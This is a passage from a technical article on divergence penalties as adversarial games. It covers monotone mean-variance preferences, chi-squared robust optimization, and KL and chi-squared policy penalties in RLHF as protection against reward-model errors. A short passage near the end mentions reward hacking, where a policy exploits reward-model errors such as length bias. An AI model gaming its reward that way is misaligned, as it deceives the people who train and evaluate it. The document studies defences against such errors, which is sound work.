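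Maccheroni and colleagues repair this by returning to the adversary and defining the value of a prospect as the minimum of E_Q[X] + λχ²(Q‖P) over genuine probability distributions Q. They call this criterion monotone mean-variance preferences. It can't penalize a higher reward, because raising a reward never lowers E_Q[X] for any fixed Q. It equals mean minus variance for prospects whose reward never exceeds E_P[X] + 2λ. For other prospects, its value is at least as high as the mean-variance score. They prove that it is the lowest of all monotone criteria that agree with mean-variance on the first group of prospects. Since none of these criteria falls below the mean-variance score, the lowest is also the closest to it.

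To compute it, we replace every reward above κ with κ, then apply the ordinary mean-variance formula. For the first prospect, κ is 2.5, so the truncated rewards are 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.5. Their mean is 2 and their variance is 0.375, which gives 2 − 0.375 = 1.625.

The difference can be large in a portfolio. In another of their examples, an investor with λ = 0.05 divides wealth between a safe asset that returns 1 and a risky asset with five possible returns, from 0.97 to 1.05. Both criteria recommend investing 2.083 times the investor's wealth in the risky asset, with borrowed money. Now raise only the best return, which has probability 0.1:

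| Best return of the risky asset | Mean-variance holding | Monotone mean-variance holding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.083 | 2.083 |
| 1.10 | 1.357 | 1.838 |
| 1.50 | 0.247 | 1.838 |
| 3.00 | 0.057 | 1.838 |

As the asset's best return rises, the mean-variance investor cuts the holding to almost nothing, even though the asset has only improved. The monotone investor reduces the holding a little at first, because the higher best return lets them give up some exposure in the bad states, and then keeps it constant.

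But the repaired value can also stay the same when a reward increases. Truncating the prospect that pays 1, 2, 3 and 5 gives the same four numbers as truncating the other, so a monotone mean-variance investor is indifferent between them. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) shows that whenever the worst-case density is zero on some set of outcomes, a higher reward there has no effect on the value. A KL adversary gives every possible outcome some weight, because exp(−X/λ) is always positive, so the KL value rises whenever any possible reward rises.

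### Other divergences, close to the trusted distribution

How special is χ²? For small changes in probability, hardly at all. Take any f with a continuous second derivative near 1, and expand it:

f(1 + h) ≈ f′(1) · h + ½ f″(1) · h²

The first term averages to zero, so for small h the divergence D_f is about f″(1)/2 times χ². An adversary with a large λ makes only small changes, and substituting λf″(1)/2 for λ in the χ² formula gives

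min over Q of { E_Q[X] + λ D_f(Q‖P) } ≈ E_P[X] − Var_P(X)/(2λ f″(1))

For KL, f″(1) = 1, which gives the Var_P(X)/(2λ) term in the earlier series. For χ², f″(1) = 2, so a KL penalty with coefficient λ and a χ² penalty with coefficient λ/2 have the same effect to this order. The ball form subtracts √(2ρ · Var_P(X)/f″(1)).

The divergences start to differ at the next term. For bounded rewards and an f with enough derivatives, it is

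−f‴(1) · κ₃ / (6 f″(1)³ λ²)

where κ₃ is again the third cumulant. The third derivative f‴(1) is 0 for χ² and −1 for KL. It is −2 for KL with its arguments swapped, KL(P‖Q), which comes from f(t) = −log t. The last of these adversaries is the most sensitive to skewness. The table applies all three to the gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, with the χ² coefficient set to λ/2 so that the variance terms match:

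| λ | χ² | KL(Q‖P) | KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.955 | 8.954 | 8.952 |
| 10 | 8.55 | 8.41 | 8.16 |
| 5 | 8.10 | 7.53 | 6.75 |

The choice of divergence makes almost no difference at λ = 100, but at λ = 5, which is half the range of the rewards, it changes the deduction from the mean by a factor of 2.5.

The variance term requires f to be smooth at t = 1. Total variation comes from f(t) = ½|t − 1|, which has a corner at t = 1 and so no second derivative there. If the adversary may use only outcomes that P allows, moving a probability of ε from the best outcome to the worst adds λε to the penalty and lowers the mean by ε times the range of the rewards. When λ exceeds the range, the adversary leaves P unchanged, and no variance term appears.

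Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove the ball version for data, where P is the empirical distribution of n observations and the radius is ρ/n. For every f that is three times differentiable near 1, scaled so that f″(1) = 2, the deduction approaches √(ρ · Var/n) as n grows. This suggests setting ρ = 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The best and worst cases for a mean then lie about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed mean, which is the usual 95% confidence interval. Duchi and colleagues also extend the result to the best achievable value in an optimization problem, if the optimal decision is unique.

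According to *Robust empirical optimization is almost the same as mean–variance optimization* (2018), a small divergence penalty always lowers the expected reward on the observed data, but it lowers the variance by an order of magnitude more. This is because the mean is flat at its maximum. Moving the decision a distance t away from the maximum lowers the mean in proportion to t², while the variance is usually not flat there and falls in proportion to t. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, find the same pattern for performance on new data and use it to choose the size of the penalty.

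### A convex substitute for a variance penalty

Statisticians have a reason of their own to want a variance term. Someone who fits a model chooses parameters θ to minimize the average loss on n examples. For parameters whose loss varies a lot from example to example, this average is a less reliable guide to the true expected loss. It is therefore natural to minimize

average loss + √(c · Var(loss)/n)

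with c a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil studied this idea and proved guarantees for it, but the objective is generally not convex, even if the loss is, so an optimizer may get stuck in a local minimum. Duchi and Namkoong give a small example with the loss |θ − X|, where X is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The variance of this loss is 0.56 at θ = 0, falls to 0.50 at θ = ±0.25, rises again, and is 2 for every θ beyond ±2. A convex function can't have two separate valleys, and it can't rise and then level off.

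They replace the variance term with an adversary who reweights the examples within a χ² ball of radius ρ = c/n to raise the average loss. For each fixed set of weights, the weighted average of convex losses is convex in θ. The worst case is the maximum of these convex functions, so it is also convex.

Since the adversary now wants high losses, the formula and its condition are mirror images of those above. The worst-case average is

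average loss + √(c · Var(loss)/n)

exactly when no example's loss is more than √(Var(loss)/ρ) below the average. If M is the range of the losses, n ≥ cM²/Var(loss) is enough to ensure this. When the condition fails, the robust loss is lower than the variance-penalized one, by at most cM/n. This gap is what lets a convex function stand in for a nonconvex one: the two agree where the worst-case weights are genuine probabilities and separate where they would not be.

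Training is ordinary gradient descent with one extra step. Before each update, the program computes the loss on every example and then finds the worst-case weights, which takes little more time than sorting the losses. It uses these weights to average the gradients, so examples with higher losses count for more.

Duchi and Namkoong also prove a guarantee for the parameters found this way. For a linear model with losses between 0 and M, the true expected loss of the chosen parameters is, with high probability, at most

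min over θ of { expected loss + 2√(c · Var(loss)/n) } + 5.5 · Mc/n

The constant c must grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters times log n. If some θ has low expected loss and low variance, the square root is small and the excess shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. The usual guarantees for minimizing the average loss shrink like 1/√n unless the problem has additional favorable structure.

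They construct a one-dimensional example, which they call contrived, where this difference occurs. The task is to estimate a median, and the loss has zero variance at the correct answer. In large samples, minimizing the average loss misses the optimum by at least 1/√n with a probability of roughly one third. The robust method comes within 45 · log(n)/n of the optimum with a probability of at least 1 − 4/n. Because the constant 45 is large, this bound drops below 1/√n only when n exceeds about 330,000.

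Two of their three experiments use real data. In one of these, the task is to predict whether the HIV-1 protease enzyme will cut a given protein fragment, using 6,590 labeled fragments of which 1,360 are positive. They repeated the experiment 50 times, training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest:

| | Average loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| Test error, all fragments | 6.39% | 5.67% |
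| Test error, rare class (cut) | 18.79% | 14.65% |
| Test error, common class (not cut) | 3.17% | 3.32% |
| Logistic loss on the test data | 0.171 | 0.303 |

Ordinary training does well on the common class and poorly on the rare one. The adversary puts more weight on the badly classified fragments, many of them in the rare class, and the model improves there while barely getting worse elsewhere. But the logistic loss, which ordinary training minimizes, got much worse. Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain why the errors fell while the loss rose.

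The theory in the same paper doesn't cover this result. The model has 50,960 parameters, far more than the number of training examples, so the guarantee above is vacuous. The χ² radius in the robust column is also about 3.4. Since a variance can't exceed M²/4, the simple sufficient condition for exactness fails at any radius above 0.25, and it's unclear whether the robust loss still equals average plus standard deviation here. The experiment is good evidence that worst-case reweighting helps a neglected class, but weaker evidence for variance regularization itself.

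The other experiment on real data, with 804,414 Reuters news articles, shows the same benefit and its limit. For economics, the rarest of four topics, the classifier's recall rose from 67.6% to 76.8%, while its precision fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. With a radius ten times larger, recall rose only to 79.7% and precision fell to 74.8%.

### How much can such methods gain?

*Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lam and Wang, August 2026) gives a fairly discouraging answer for the loss itself. Lam and Wang measure a method by its excess risk, the gap between the true expected loss of its parameters and the lowest possible expected loss. In standard smooth problems, minimizing the average loss gives an expected excess risk of about C/n. They call an improvement first-order if it lowers C. A second-order improvement changes only a smaller term of order 1/n²,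 whose share of the total vanishes as data accumulate.

They prove that distributionally robust optimization, penalties on the parameters, shrinkage and several related methods can achieve at most second-order improvements unless they bring in correct additional information. The argument resembles the one showing that robustness sacrifices little, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose a method systematically shifts the fitted parameters by a distance t. The shift causes a bias, which increases the expected loss by an amount proportional to t². It may also cancel some of the random error in the fit, which reduces the expected loss by an amount proportional to t/n. The best t is then of order 1/n, and the net gain is of order 1/n².

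With the radius c/n from the previous section, t is of order 1/√n. This is too large, because the bias then adds a term of order 1/n, the same order as the excess risk. Duchi and Namkoong found this extra term in their large-sample analysis. It is zero if the standard deviation of the loss has zero gradient at the best parameters, because reducing the variance then doesn't move the solution away from them.

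That exception is also where a χ² method can achieve a first-order gain. If the worst-case problem has the same solution as the original one, there is no bias, and the radius can stay fixed as n grows. This holds, for example, in linear regression with symmetric noise. For a gain, Lam and Wang also require the shift to be correlated with the random error in the fit. With squared error, this condition fails when the fourth moment of the noise equals three times the square of its variance, as it does for normal noise. With absolute error, it fails under Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than normal noise. In both examples, ordinary fitting is already maximum likelihood, so no first-order gain is possible.

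Any gain may come from optimism instead of pessimism. Lam and Wang allow the radius to be "negative", meaning that an ally instead of an adversary picks the most favorable weights in the ball. Under squared error, an adversary puts more weight on large residuals, which makes the fit more precise when the noise has lighter tails than the normal distribution and less precise when it has heavier tails. Laplace noise has heavier tails, so the first-order gain there comes from the ally, who gives outliers less weight. For estimating a mean, the simplest case, their formula for the best correction based on the same information implies that excess risk falls by about 14% under Laplace noise and by 70% under uniform noise.

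They also tested the methods on a stock-ordering problem, using sales data from restaurants, bakeries and shops. For each of three datasets, they combined the methods with three ways of forecasting demand. The χ² method raised profit by 0.01% to 0.85%, even though they used the test results to choose its radius. One of their methods, which adds a separately trained prediction of average demand, raised profit by 0.5% to 7.7%, a statistically significant improvement in eight of the nine combinations.

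These findings are compatible with those of Duchi and Namkoong. The median problem falls outside the standard smooth setting because its distribution changes with n and has less and less curvature at the optimum. In the HIV-1 experiment, classification errors improved, especially in the rare class, but the average loss, which is the subject of Lam and Wang's theory, got worse. A χ² adversary is therefore most useful to someone who cares about something other than the average, such as the cases that an average-loss fit neglects or a bound on the loss under a changed distribution.

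## Penalizing the policy protects against changes in the reward

When the penalty βD_f(π‖π0) applies to the agent's policy, the adversary moves after the agent has chosen π. It subtracts an error δ from the proxy reward and incurs a penalty for doing so.

### The game behind the penalty

With g = δ/β, the variational formula becomes

β D_f(π‖π0) = sup over δ of { E_π[δ] − β E_π0[f*(δ/β)] }

Subtracting this from E_π[r̂] turns the supremum into a minimum:

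max over π of { E_π[r̂] − β D_f(π‖π0) }

equals

max over π, min over δ of { E_π[r̂ − δ] + β E_π0[f*(δ/β)] }

The agent receives r̂ − δ, which is one candidate for r*. The adversary's gain is an average over the responses that π gives, while the price is an average over the responses that π0 gives. The most profitable errors are therefore on responses that training has made much more common. At each response the adversary raises δ until a little more error would cost as much as it gains, which happens at

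δ = β f′(π/π0)

The worst-case change in the reward is the derivative of the penalty. Wu and colleagues use a similar idea, which they call "derivative-as-uncertainty", and note that it works for any f-divergence.

### What a KL adversary can change

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, set out this game for a KL penalty and a single choice. It is tidiest with the conjugate e^s − 1 that Kuhn and colleagues use, because leaving the reward alone then costs nothing. The price is β(E_π0[exp(δ/β)] − 1), and the worst change is

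δ = β log(π/π0)

At this δ, E_π0[exp(δ/β)] is the average of π/π0 under π0, which is 1, so the adversary pays nothing. The whole penalty appears as lost reward, E_π[δ] = β KL(π‖π0). We can therefore drop the price and give the adversary a constraint instead:

E_π0[exp(δ/β)] ≤ 1

The Donsker–Varadhan formula gives E_π[δ/β] ≤ KL(π‖π0) + log E_π0[exp(δ/β)]. The last term is at most zero for every δ in this set, so no δ in the set can lower the expected reward by more than β KL(π‖π0). Brekelmans and colleagues call the set of δ the feasible set and the set of corresponding rewards r̂ − δ the robust set.

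In the earlier two-response example, training raises the probability of a rare response from 0.01 to 0.10. With β = 1, the KL adversary lowers the reward of the rare response by log 10 = 2.30 and raises the reward of the common one by 0.095. The average reward under π falls by 0.144, which is the KL divergence. Because of the constraint, the adversary can subtract more from the rare response only by adding more to the common one, which π still gives 90% of the time.

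The constraint also caps the error on any single response. If π0 gives a response with probability p, then δ on that response is at most β log(1/p). For a response that π0 gives once in 10,000 samples, the cap is 9.2 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 0.1. An error of 5 on that response is therefore impossible at β = 0.1, but the adversary can choose it at β = 1 if it also adds about 0.015 to every other reward.

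### What a chi-squared adversary can change

For χ² the conjugate is s + s²/4, which gives a price of E_π0[δ] + E_π0[δ²]/(4β). Adding a constant to δ raises the adversary's gain and the linear part of the price equally, so the adversary picks the constant that minimizes the squared part. This makes δ average to zero under π0, and the price becomes

Var_π0(δ)/(4β)

with the worst change

δ = 2β(π/π0 − 1)

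The conjugate has a different form for s < −2, but the adversary never uses those values because a density ratio cannot be negative, which keeps δ at or above −2β. The variance term is therefore exact for every policy, unlike "mean minus variance" in the game over probabilities.

In the two-response example with β = 1, the χ² adversary subtracts 18 from the reward of the rare response and adds 0.18 to the reward of the common one. This lowers the agent's expected reward by 1.64. The adversary incurs a penalty of 0.82, and the difference between the two is the χ² divergence, 0.82.

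A constraint can replace this price too. The feasible set is

E_π0[δ] + Var_π0(δ)/(4β) ≤ 0

and the worst change inside it is the one above minus the constant βχ²(π‖π0). In the example, the adversary then subtracts 17.2 from the rare response and adds 1.0 to the common one, for an average loss of 0.82. Brekelmans and colleagues obtain the same expression, constant included, from a family of divergences that contains half of χ².

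### A fixed budget of reward error

Suppose an engineer has checked the reward model on samples from π0 and believes that the standard deviation of the error there is at most ε, so that Var_π0(δ) ≤ ε². Then no price is needed. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[δ] − E_π0[δ] = E_π0[(π/π0 − 1)(δ − E_π0[δ])] ≤ ε √χ²(π‖π0)

The left side is how much the proxy overstates the gain of π over π0. The true gain is therefore at least the proxy gain minus ε√χ². A constant added to δ cancels, so the arbitrary overall level of r̂ does not matter.

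The penalty form gives a looser bound. For every β > 0, the overstatement is at most

β χ²(π‖π0) + ε²/(4β)

The first term is the penalty, and the second comes from an error as large as the budget allows. Minimizing over β gives β = ε/(2√χ²), where the two terms are equal and sum to ε√χ². With ε = 0.5 and the example's χ² of 0.818, the best β is 0.28 and the bound is 0.45. At β = 1 the bound is 0.88, and at β = 0.1 it is 0.71.

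The best β falls as the policy moves away from π0, so a fixed β is best for a given error budget ε at only one distance, χ² = ε²/(4β²). An engineer who trusts the estimate of ε can penalize ε√χ² directly instead.

### Indifference at the optimum

So far π has been any policy. Putting the best policy under a KL penalty, which is proportional to π0 · exp(r̂/β), into the worst change gives

δ = r̂ − V, where V = β log E_π0[exp(r̂/β)]

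Hence r̂ − δ equals V for every response. Ortega and Lee prove this indifference property and connect it with Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. When both sides mix their choices in such an equilibrium, each makes the other indifferent among the options in use. Here is an example with three responses and β = 1:

| Response | π0 | Proxy reward r̂ | Best policy | Worst δ | r̂ − δ |
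|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.175 | −1.23 | 1.23 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.238 | −0.23 | 1.23 |
| C | 0.10 | 3 | 0.587 | 1.77 | 1.23 |

Every response is worth 1.23 after the adversary's move, but the agent would do worse by always giving C, because the adversary moves second and can respond to that policy. It can subtract log 10 = 2.30 from C's reward, which leaves 0.70. If the agent stays at π0, the adversary cannot lower its expected reward, but that reward is only 0.60. The mixture in the table guarantees 1.23, and no other policy guarantees as much.

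The property holds for the optimal policy, but Brekelmans and colleagues show that it fails for suboptimal policies, although these also have worst-case errors. Even for the optimal policy, it can fail for responses that the policy never gives. A χ² penalty can reduce a low-scoring response's probability to zero, and that response's modified reward then stays below that of the others.

In the worst case, then, all the differences in r̂ between responses are errors, and the reward model has learned nothing about which response is better. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) includes a theorem that a penalized policy is exactly optimal for the worst-case reward. The theorem is less informative for a single choice with a KL penalty, because the worst-case reward is then the same for every response, which makes every policy optimal.

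### Why the variance changes sign

Under a χ² penalty, the agent's best policy for the same three responses has the density ratio

π/π0 = 1 + (r̂ − E_π0[r̂])/(2β)

as long as no proxy reward lies more than 2β below the mean. The value of the penalized objective is

E_π0[r̂] + Var_π0(r̂)/(4β)

The earlier problem, in which an adversary changed the probabilities, gave the same expression with a minus sign, because the adversary reweighted outcomes toward low rewards and the agent here reweights responses toward high ones. Replacing r̂ by −r̂ turns one problem into the other.

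This sum already includes the reward adversary's effect. In the example, r̂ has mean 0.60 and variance 0.84 under π0. With β = 1, the policy gives the three responses probabilities 0.42, 0.36 and 0.22, which raises the average proxy reward by Var/(2β) = 0.42. The adversary lowers the reward by half that amount, Var/(4β) = 0.21, so the value is 0.60 + 0.42 − 0.21 = 0.81.

For KL, Ortega and Lee cover both cases with one formula, which with a coefficient c reads

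c log E_π0[exp(r̂/c)]

A positive c gives the value for an agent with a KL penalty of β = c, while a negative c gives the earlier worst case over probabilities, with λ = −c. For a large positive c, the value is close to the mean plus Var/(2c), and as c shrinks to zero it approaches the highest reward.

A penalty on the policy therefore doesn't make an agent avoid variable proxy rewards. Lowering the score of responses whose reward is uncertain requires a separate adversary. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes one. It represents the reward of each response by a distribution, for example the scores from an ensemble of reward models, and lets an adversary reweight the models with a KL penalty. The adjusted reward is roughly the mean score minus a multiple of the variance of the models' scores. If eight of ten models score a response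 at 5 and two score it at 0, the mean is 4 and the adjusted reward with a penalty coefficient of 1 is 1.58.

This variance measures how much the models disagree about one response, whereas the variance that the policy penalty adds measures the spread of r̂ across responses. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the policy penalty and for the adversary that reweights the models, but they do so for simplicity and say the two values can differ. The two coefficients serve different purposes.

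### A guaranteed level, not a guaranteed improvement

For every true reward r* = r̂ − δ in the robust set,

E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r̂] − β D_f(π‖π0)

This holds for any policy, optimal or not. Brekelmans and colleagues describe it as a form of zero-shot generalization, because the policy still achieves at least the penalized objective under a reward it was not trained on.

The guarantee does not ensure that training improves on the reference policy. In the three-response example, if r̂ underrates A and B by 3 and overrates C by 2.25, the true rewards are 3, 4 and 0.75. This error is feasible for the KL adversary at β = 1, since E_π0[exp(δ)] is 0.99. The trained policy's average true reward is then 1.92, which is above the guaranteed 1.23 but below the reference policy's 3.08.

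By Jensen's inequality, the adversary's constraint E_π0[exp(δ/β)] ≤ 1 implies that δ averages to zero or less under π0. To make large positive errors on some responses, the adversary must make the proxy too low on average, which raises the true reward of π0 as well. The overall level of r̂ is arbitrary, so a guaranteed reward of 1.23 means little without a comparison.

The version relative to π0 is more useful. For χ², the true gain over π0 is at least

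proxy gain − β χ²(π‖π0) − Var_π0(δ)/(4β)

If no proxy reward is more than 2β below the mean, the first two terms together equal Var_π0(r̂)/(4β) at the best policy. Training therefore helps whenever the error varies less under π0 than the proxy reward does. In the example, the proxy reward has a variance of 0.84 and the error has a variance of 2.48, so training is not guaranteed to help.

### Many steps instead of one

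In reinforcement learning an agent usually makes a series of choices, and each affects which states come next. Husain and colleagues handle this through the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state and action. They let Ω be any convex penalty on the occupancy measure and prove that the best penalized value equals

min over r′ of { best achievable return under r′ + β Ω*((r̂ − r′)/β) }

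where r′ is the reward after the adversary's change and Ω* is the convex conjugate of Ω. An f-divergence from a reference is one choice of Ω.

Brekelmans and colleagues describe the worst change to the reward when the penalty applies to the policy in each state. At the optimum, this change equals the advantage of each action the policy uses. The advantage is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Subtracting it from the reward makes these actions equally good.

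They illustrate this with a small grid world. The agent moves up, down, left or right, earns 5 for reaching a pill, loses 1 for stepping into water and gets nothing otherwise. The reference policy picks each direction with probability one quarter. In the cell to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down toward the water. With a strong penalty, the agent often makes moves other than the best one, and its policy withstands large cuts to the best move's reward. With a weak penalty, the agent follows nearly a fixed path, and its policy withstands only small cuts. In exchange for this protection, the strongly penalized agent gets a lower value of its objective.

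The constraint applies to each state separately, so the adversary cannot make smaller errors in one state in exchange for larger errors in another. For a language model that answers single prompts, each prompt is a state. According to *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewarding randomness in the choice of actions protects against an adversary with local information, while rewarding variety in the states visited protects against one with global information. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, set a single limit on errors across all states and also derive a penalty on how often the agent visits them. Their policies were less conservative than those that guard against errors in each state separately.

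### The reference policy matters even when it is uniform

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness. With n actions, the entropy equals log n minus the KL divergence from the uniform policy. The constant log n doesn't affect which policy is best, so an entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward a uniform reference train the same agent, although they describe different adversaries.

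*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) analyzes the entropy version. In one example, two actions have rewards 2 and 1, and at a coefficient of 1 the best policy chooses them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. The worst-case reward, r − log π, is 2.31 for both actions, which is higher than either original reward. With a uniform reference policy, the worst-case reward is 1.62 for both actions, so the adversary lowers the higher reward and raises the lower one.

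Brekelmans and colleagues trace several odd conclusions to this missing constant. Without it, the original reward is not in the robust set, and a stronger entropy bonus can appear to make a policy less robust. They recommend using the divergence for the analysis, whichever form the training code uses.

Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, work in the opposite direction, choosing the set of possible reward errors first and deriving the penalty from it. If the errors in a state form a ball of radius α, the penalty is α times the length of the vector of action probabilities. Using the penalty can be much faster than searching explicitly for the worst case. In a 5-by-5 grid world with uncertain rewards and transitions, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with the search.

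The KL penalty also follows from a set in which the adversary may lower each action's reward by at most β log(π/π0). This set is smaller than the one defined by E_π0[exp(δ/β)] ≤ 1 and changes with the policy, but it gives the same worst case. The larger set depends only on π0 and β, so an engineer can write it down before training and ask whether real reward errors belong to it.

### Does the duality justify the penalty?

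The results above are suspiciously general. Husain and colleagues find an adversary for every convex penalty, and Ortega and Lee remark that one can construct an objective that makes any given policy optimal. If every penalty is robust against some change in the reward, then robustness alone is not a reason to use a particular penalty.

Suppose an engineer penalizes length by subtracting c times the average number of words in a response. This penalty is convex, and its adversary may lower the reward of each response by up to c times its length. A penalty on the number of times the letter "e" appears has the same algebra and is exactly as "robust". The two penalties differ in whether they address an error that reward models are known to make. Hahami and colleagues list length bias among the known forms of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model, but nobody has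 reason to think that reward models overrate the letter "e".

The objection therefore defeats any argument that infers safety directly from duality. Similarly, Lam and Wang find that robust methods for data-driven optimization bring no first-order gain without correct additional information.

Experiments can have the same problem. Eysenbach and Levine tested agents on four simulated control tasks. Ordinary and maximum-entropy training both did well on the original reward, but only maximum-entropy training did well on the worst-case reward. Since the worst-case reward is r − log π, its average under π is the expected reward plus the entropy, which is what maximum-entropy training maximizes. The experiment confirms that the training worked, but it doesn't test whether such reward errors occur.

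Husain and colleagues ran a more informative test with hand-chosen errors. In a pendulum task, they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or below, so the proxy overrated bad states, and then measured performance on the true reward. Some entropy regularization did better than none, but too much did worse. They found the same pattern with a simulated running robot when they added about 3 to every reward of zero or below. These results are evidence that the protection can extend to errors that no adversary optimized, but the evidence is modest because entropy also helps agents explore and can stabilize training, and comparing different amounts of entropy cannot separate these benefits from robustness.

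The duality is still useful because it replaces a vague hope about staying close to π0 with a condition on δ. For the χ² version, an engineer can draw responses from π0, have careful judges score them, and estimate Var_π0(δ). If the estimate is 0.25, then ε is 0.5, and the bound ε√χ² limits how far the proxy can overstate the gain at any given distance from π0. The estimate could also show that a penalty is too weak or stronger than necessary. A penalty justified only by the existence of an adversary cannot be checked this way.

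The worst case need not be likely, because the guarantee holds as long as the real error lies somewhere in the set. For example, an adversary who assumes that the reward model has learned nothing is unrealistic if the model predicts human choices better than chance. But if most errors in the set never happen, the agent gives up real reward to guard against them.

Restraining the policy may not be the right remedy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing the proxy. It points to large training runs that succeeded without a KL penalty, including one that used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks. That success fits the adversarial reading, because large errors in the reward are less plausible when a rule can check the answer,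 so a penalty that guards against them is less useful. When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, the same penalty may be worth using, provided that the errors it guards against resemble those the model makes.

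## Which reward errors each divergence guards against

The adversary incurs a penalty of β E_π0[f*(δ/β)] for a reward error δ. If f grows quickly at large density ratios, f* grows slowly, so the adversary can introduce large errors on responses that π0 rarely gives without incurring a large penalty. The divergence penalties that most discourage a policy from favoring rare responses therefore also protect it against the largest errors on those responses.

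The table lists six penalties, starting with the one that protects least. Reverse KL here means KL(π0‖π), and abs is the absolute value. As before, KL includes extra terms so that the adversary incurs no penalty for leaving the reward unchanged. Reverse KL also includes extra terms for this purpose.

| Penalty on the policy | f(t) | Adversary's price for δ | Errors it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
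| Total variation | ½ abs(t − 1) | E_π0[δ] if every δ is between −β/2 and β/2 | Bounded range |
| Reverse KL | −log t + t − 1 | −β E_π0[log(1 − δ/β)] if every δ is below β | No response overrated by β or more |
| KL | t log t − t + 1 | β (E_π0[exp(δ/β)] − 1) | Bounded exponential moment |
| χ² | (t − 1)² | E_π0[δ] + E_π0[δ²]/(4β) | Bounded mean square |
| Power α > 2 | abs(t − 1)^α / α | E_π0[δ] + (β/k) E_π0[abs(δ/β)^k], with k = α/(α − 1) | Bounded k-th moment, with k between 1 and 2 |
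| Cap, π/π0 ≤ 1/q | 0 up to t = 1/q, infinite beyond | E_π0[max(δ, 0)]/q | Bounded mean error |

As with χ², the formulas for total variation and the powers change when δ is far below zero, but the adversary never uses errors that negative.

*Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (Agrawal and Horel, 2020) gives the conjugate for the power family. At α = 3 the exponent k is 1.5, and as α increases k falls toward 1, so the penalty covers reward errors even when only a low moment is bounded. The α-divergences of Brekelmans and colleagues use t^α in place of abs(t − 1)^α, and their conjugate also has exponent k.

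The ordering holds for rare responses but can reverse for common ones. In a choice between two actions, Brekelmans and colleagues found that the divergence with α = 3 allowed the adversary a smaller range of reward changes than KL did. If each action has a reference probability of one half, no density ratio can exceed 2. A policy that always picks the same action has a divergence of 0.5 with α = 3 and 0.69 with KL.

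The alignment literature also uses f-divergences for purposes other than this kind of penalty. Haldar and colleagues offer KL, reverse KL, χ² and total variation as options for training language models, but their divergence measures how far apart the high-reward and low-reward responses are, so the table does not apply to that choice.

### Penalties that grow only linearly

Total variation and reverse KL don't protect against unbounded errors. As t grows, the slope of f approaches ½ for total variation and 1 for reverse KL, while for KL and χ² it increases without limit, as Kuhn and colleagues tabulate. When s exceeds the limiting slope, st − f(t) has no maximum and f*(s) is infinite. The adversary therefore can't choose an error above β/2 under total variation, or one of β or more under reverse KL. A real reward model may still make such an error, and the guarantee then doesn't apply.

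Suppose a policy moves 1% of its output to a response that π0 gives once in a million samples. The total variation and the reverse KL are both 0.01, the KL is 0.08 and the χ² is 100. If the response were a thousand times rarer, the total variation and reverse KL would still be 0.01. So if the proxy overrates this response by 1,000, the policy can raise its average error by 10 while either of those two divergences gives a penalty of 0.01β. Agrawal and Horel prove more generally that when f grows only linearly, the average error can be bounded only if the error itself is bounded, and the bound must depend on the largest error, not just on the variance.

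A KL penalty covers some unbounded errors, but which ones can depend on β. Suppose δ has an exponential distribution with mean 1 under π0. Then E_π0[exp(δ/β)] is 1/(1 − 1/β) when β is above 1 and infinite otherwise, so a KL penalty with β = 2 covers this error and one with β = 0.1 does not. For heavy-tailed errors, this expectation is infinite at every β.

### Bounding the error under the new policy

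An engineer can measure the reward error δ on samples from π0 but needs to know its average under π. The difference E_π[δ] − E_π0[δ] is the amount by which the proxy overstates the gain of π over π0. Each penalty comes with an inequality that turns a bound on δ under π0 into a bound on this difference.

**Total variation.** Let R be the range of δ. Changing π0 into π means moving a probability of TV(π, π0) from some responses to others, and each unit moved changes the average error by at most R. Hence

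E_π[δ] − E_π0[δ] ≤ R · TV(π, π0)

**KL.** Call δ sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every number s,

log E_π0[exp(s(δ − E_π0[δ]))] ≤ σ²s²/2

A normally distributed error satisfies this with σ equal to its standard deviation, and an error of range R satisfies it with σ = R/2. Putting g = s(δ − E_π0[δ]) into the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives, for s > 0,

s(E_π[δ] − E_π0[δ]) ≤ KL(π‖π0) + σ²s²/2

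Dividing by s and choosing the best value, s = √(2 KL)/σ, yields

E_π[δ] − E_π0[δ] ≤ σ √(2 KL(π‖π0))

Agrawal and Horel recover the known converse. If this bound holds for every policy, for both overstatement and understatement, then δ must be sub-Gaussian with that σ.

**Chi-squared.** The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality already bounds the shift in the mean of δ by the standard deviation of δ times √χ², which statisticians call the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound. Kuhn and colleagues show that χ² is the largest possible ratio of a squared shift in mean to a variance, so the bound cannot be improved without knowing more about δ than its variance.

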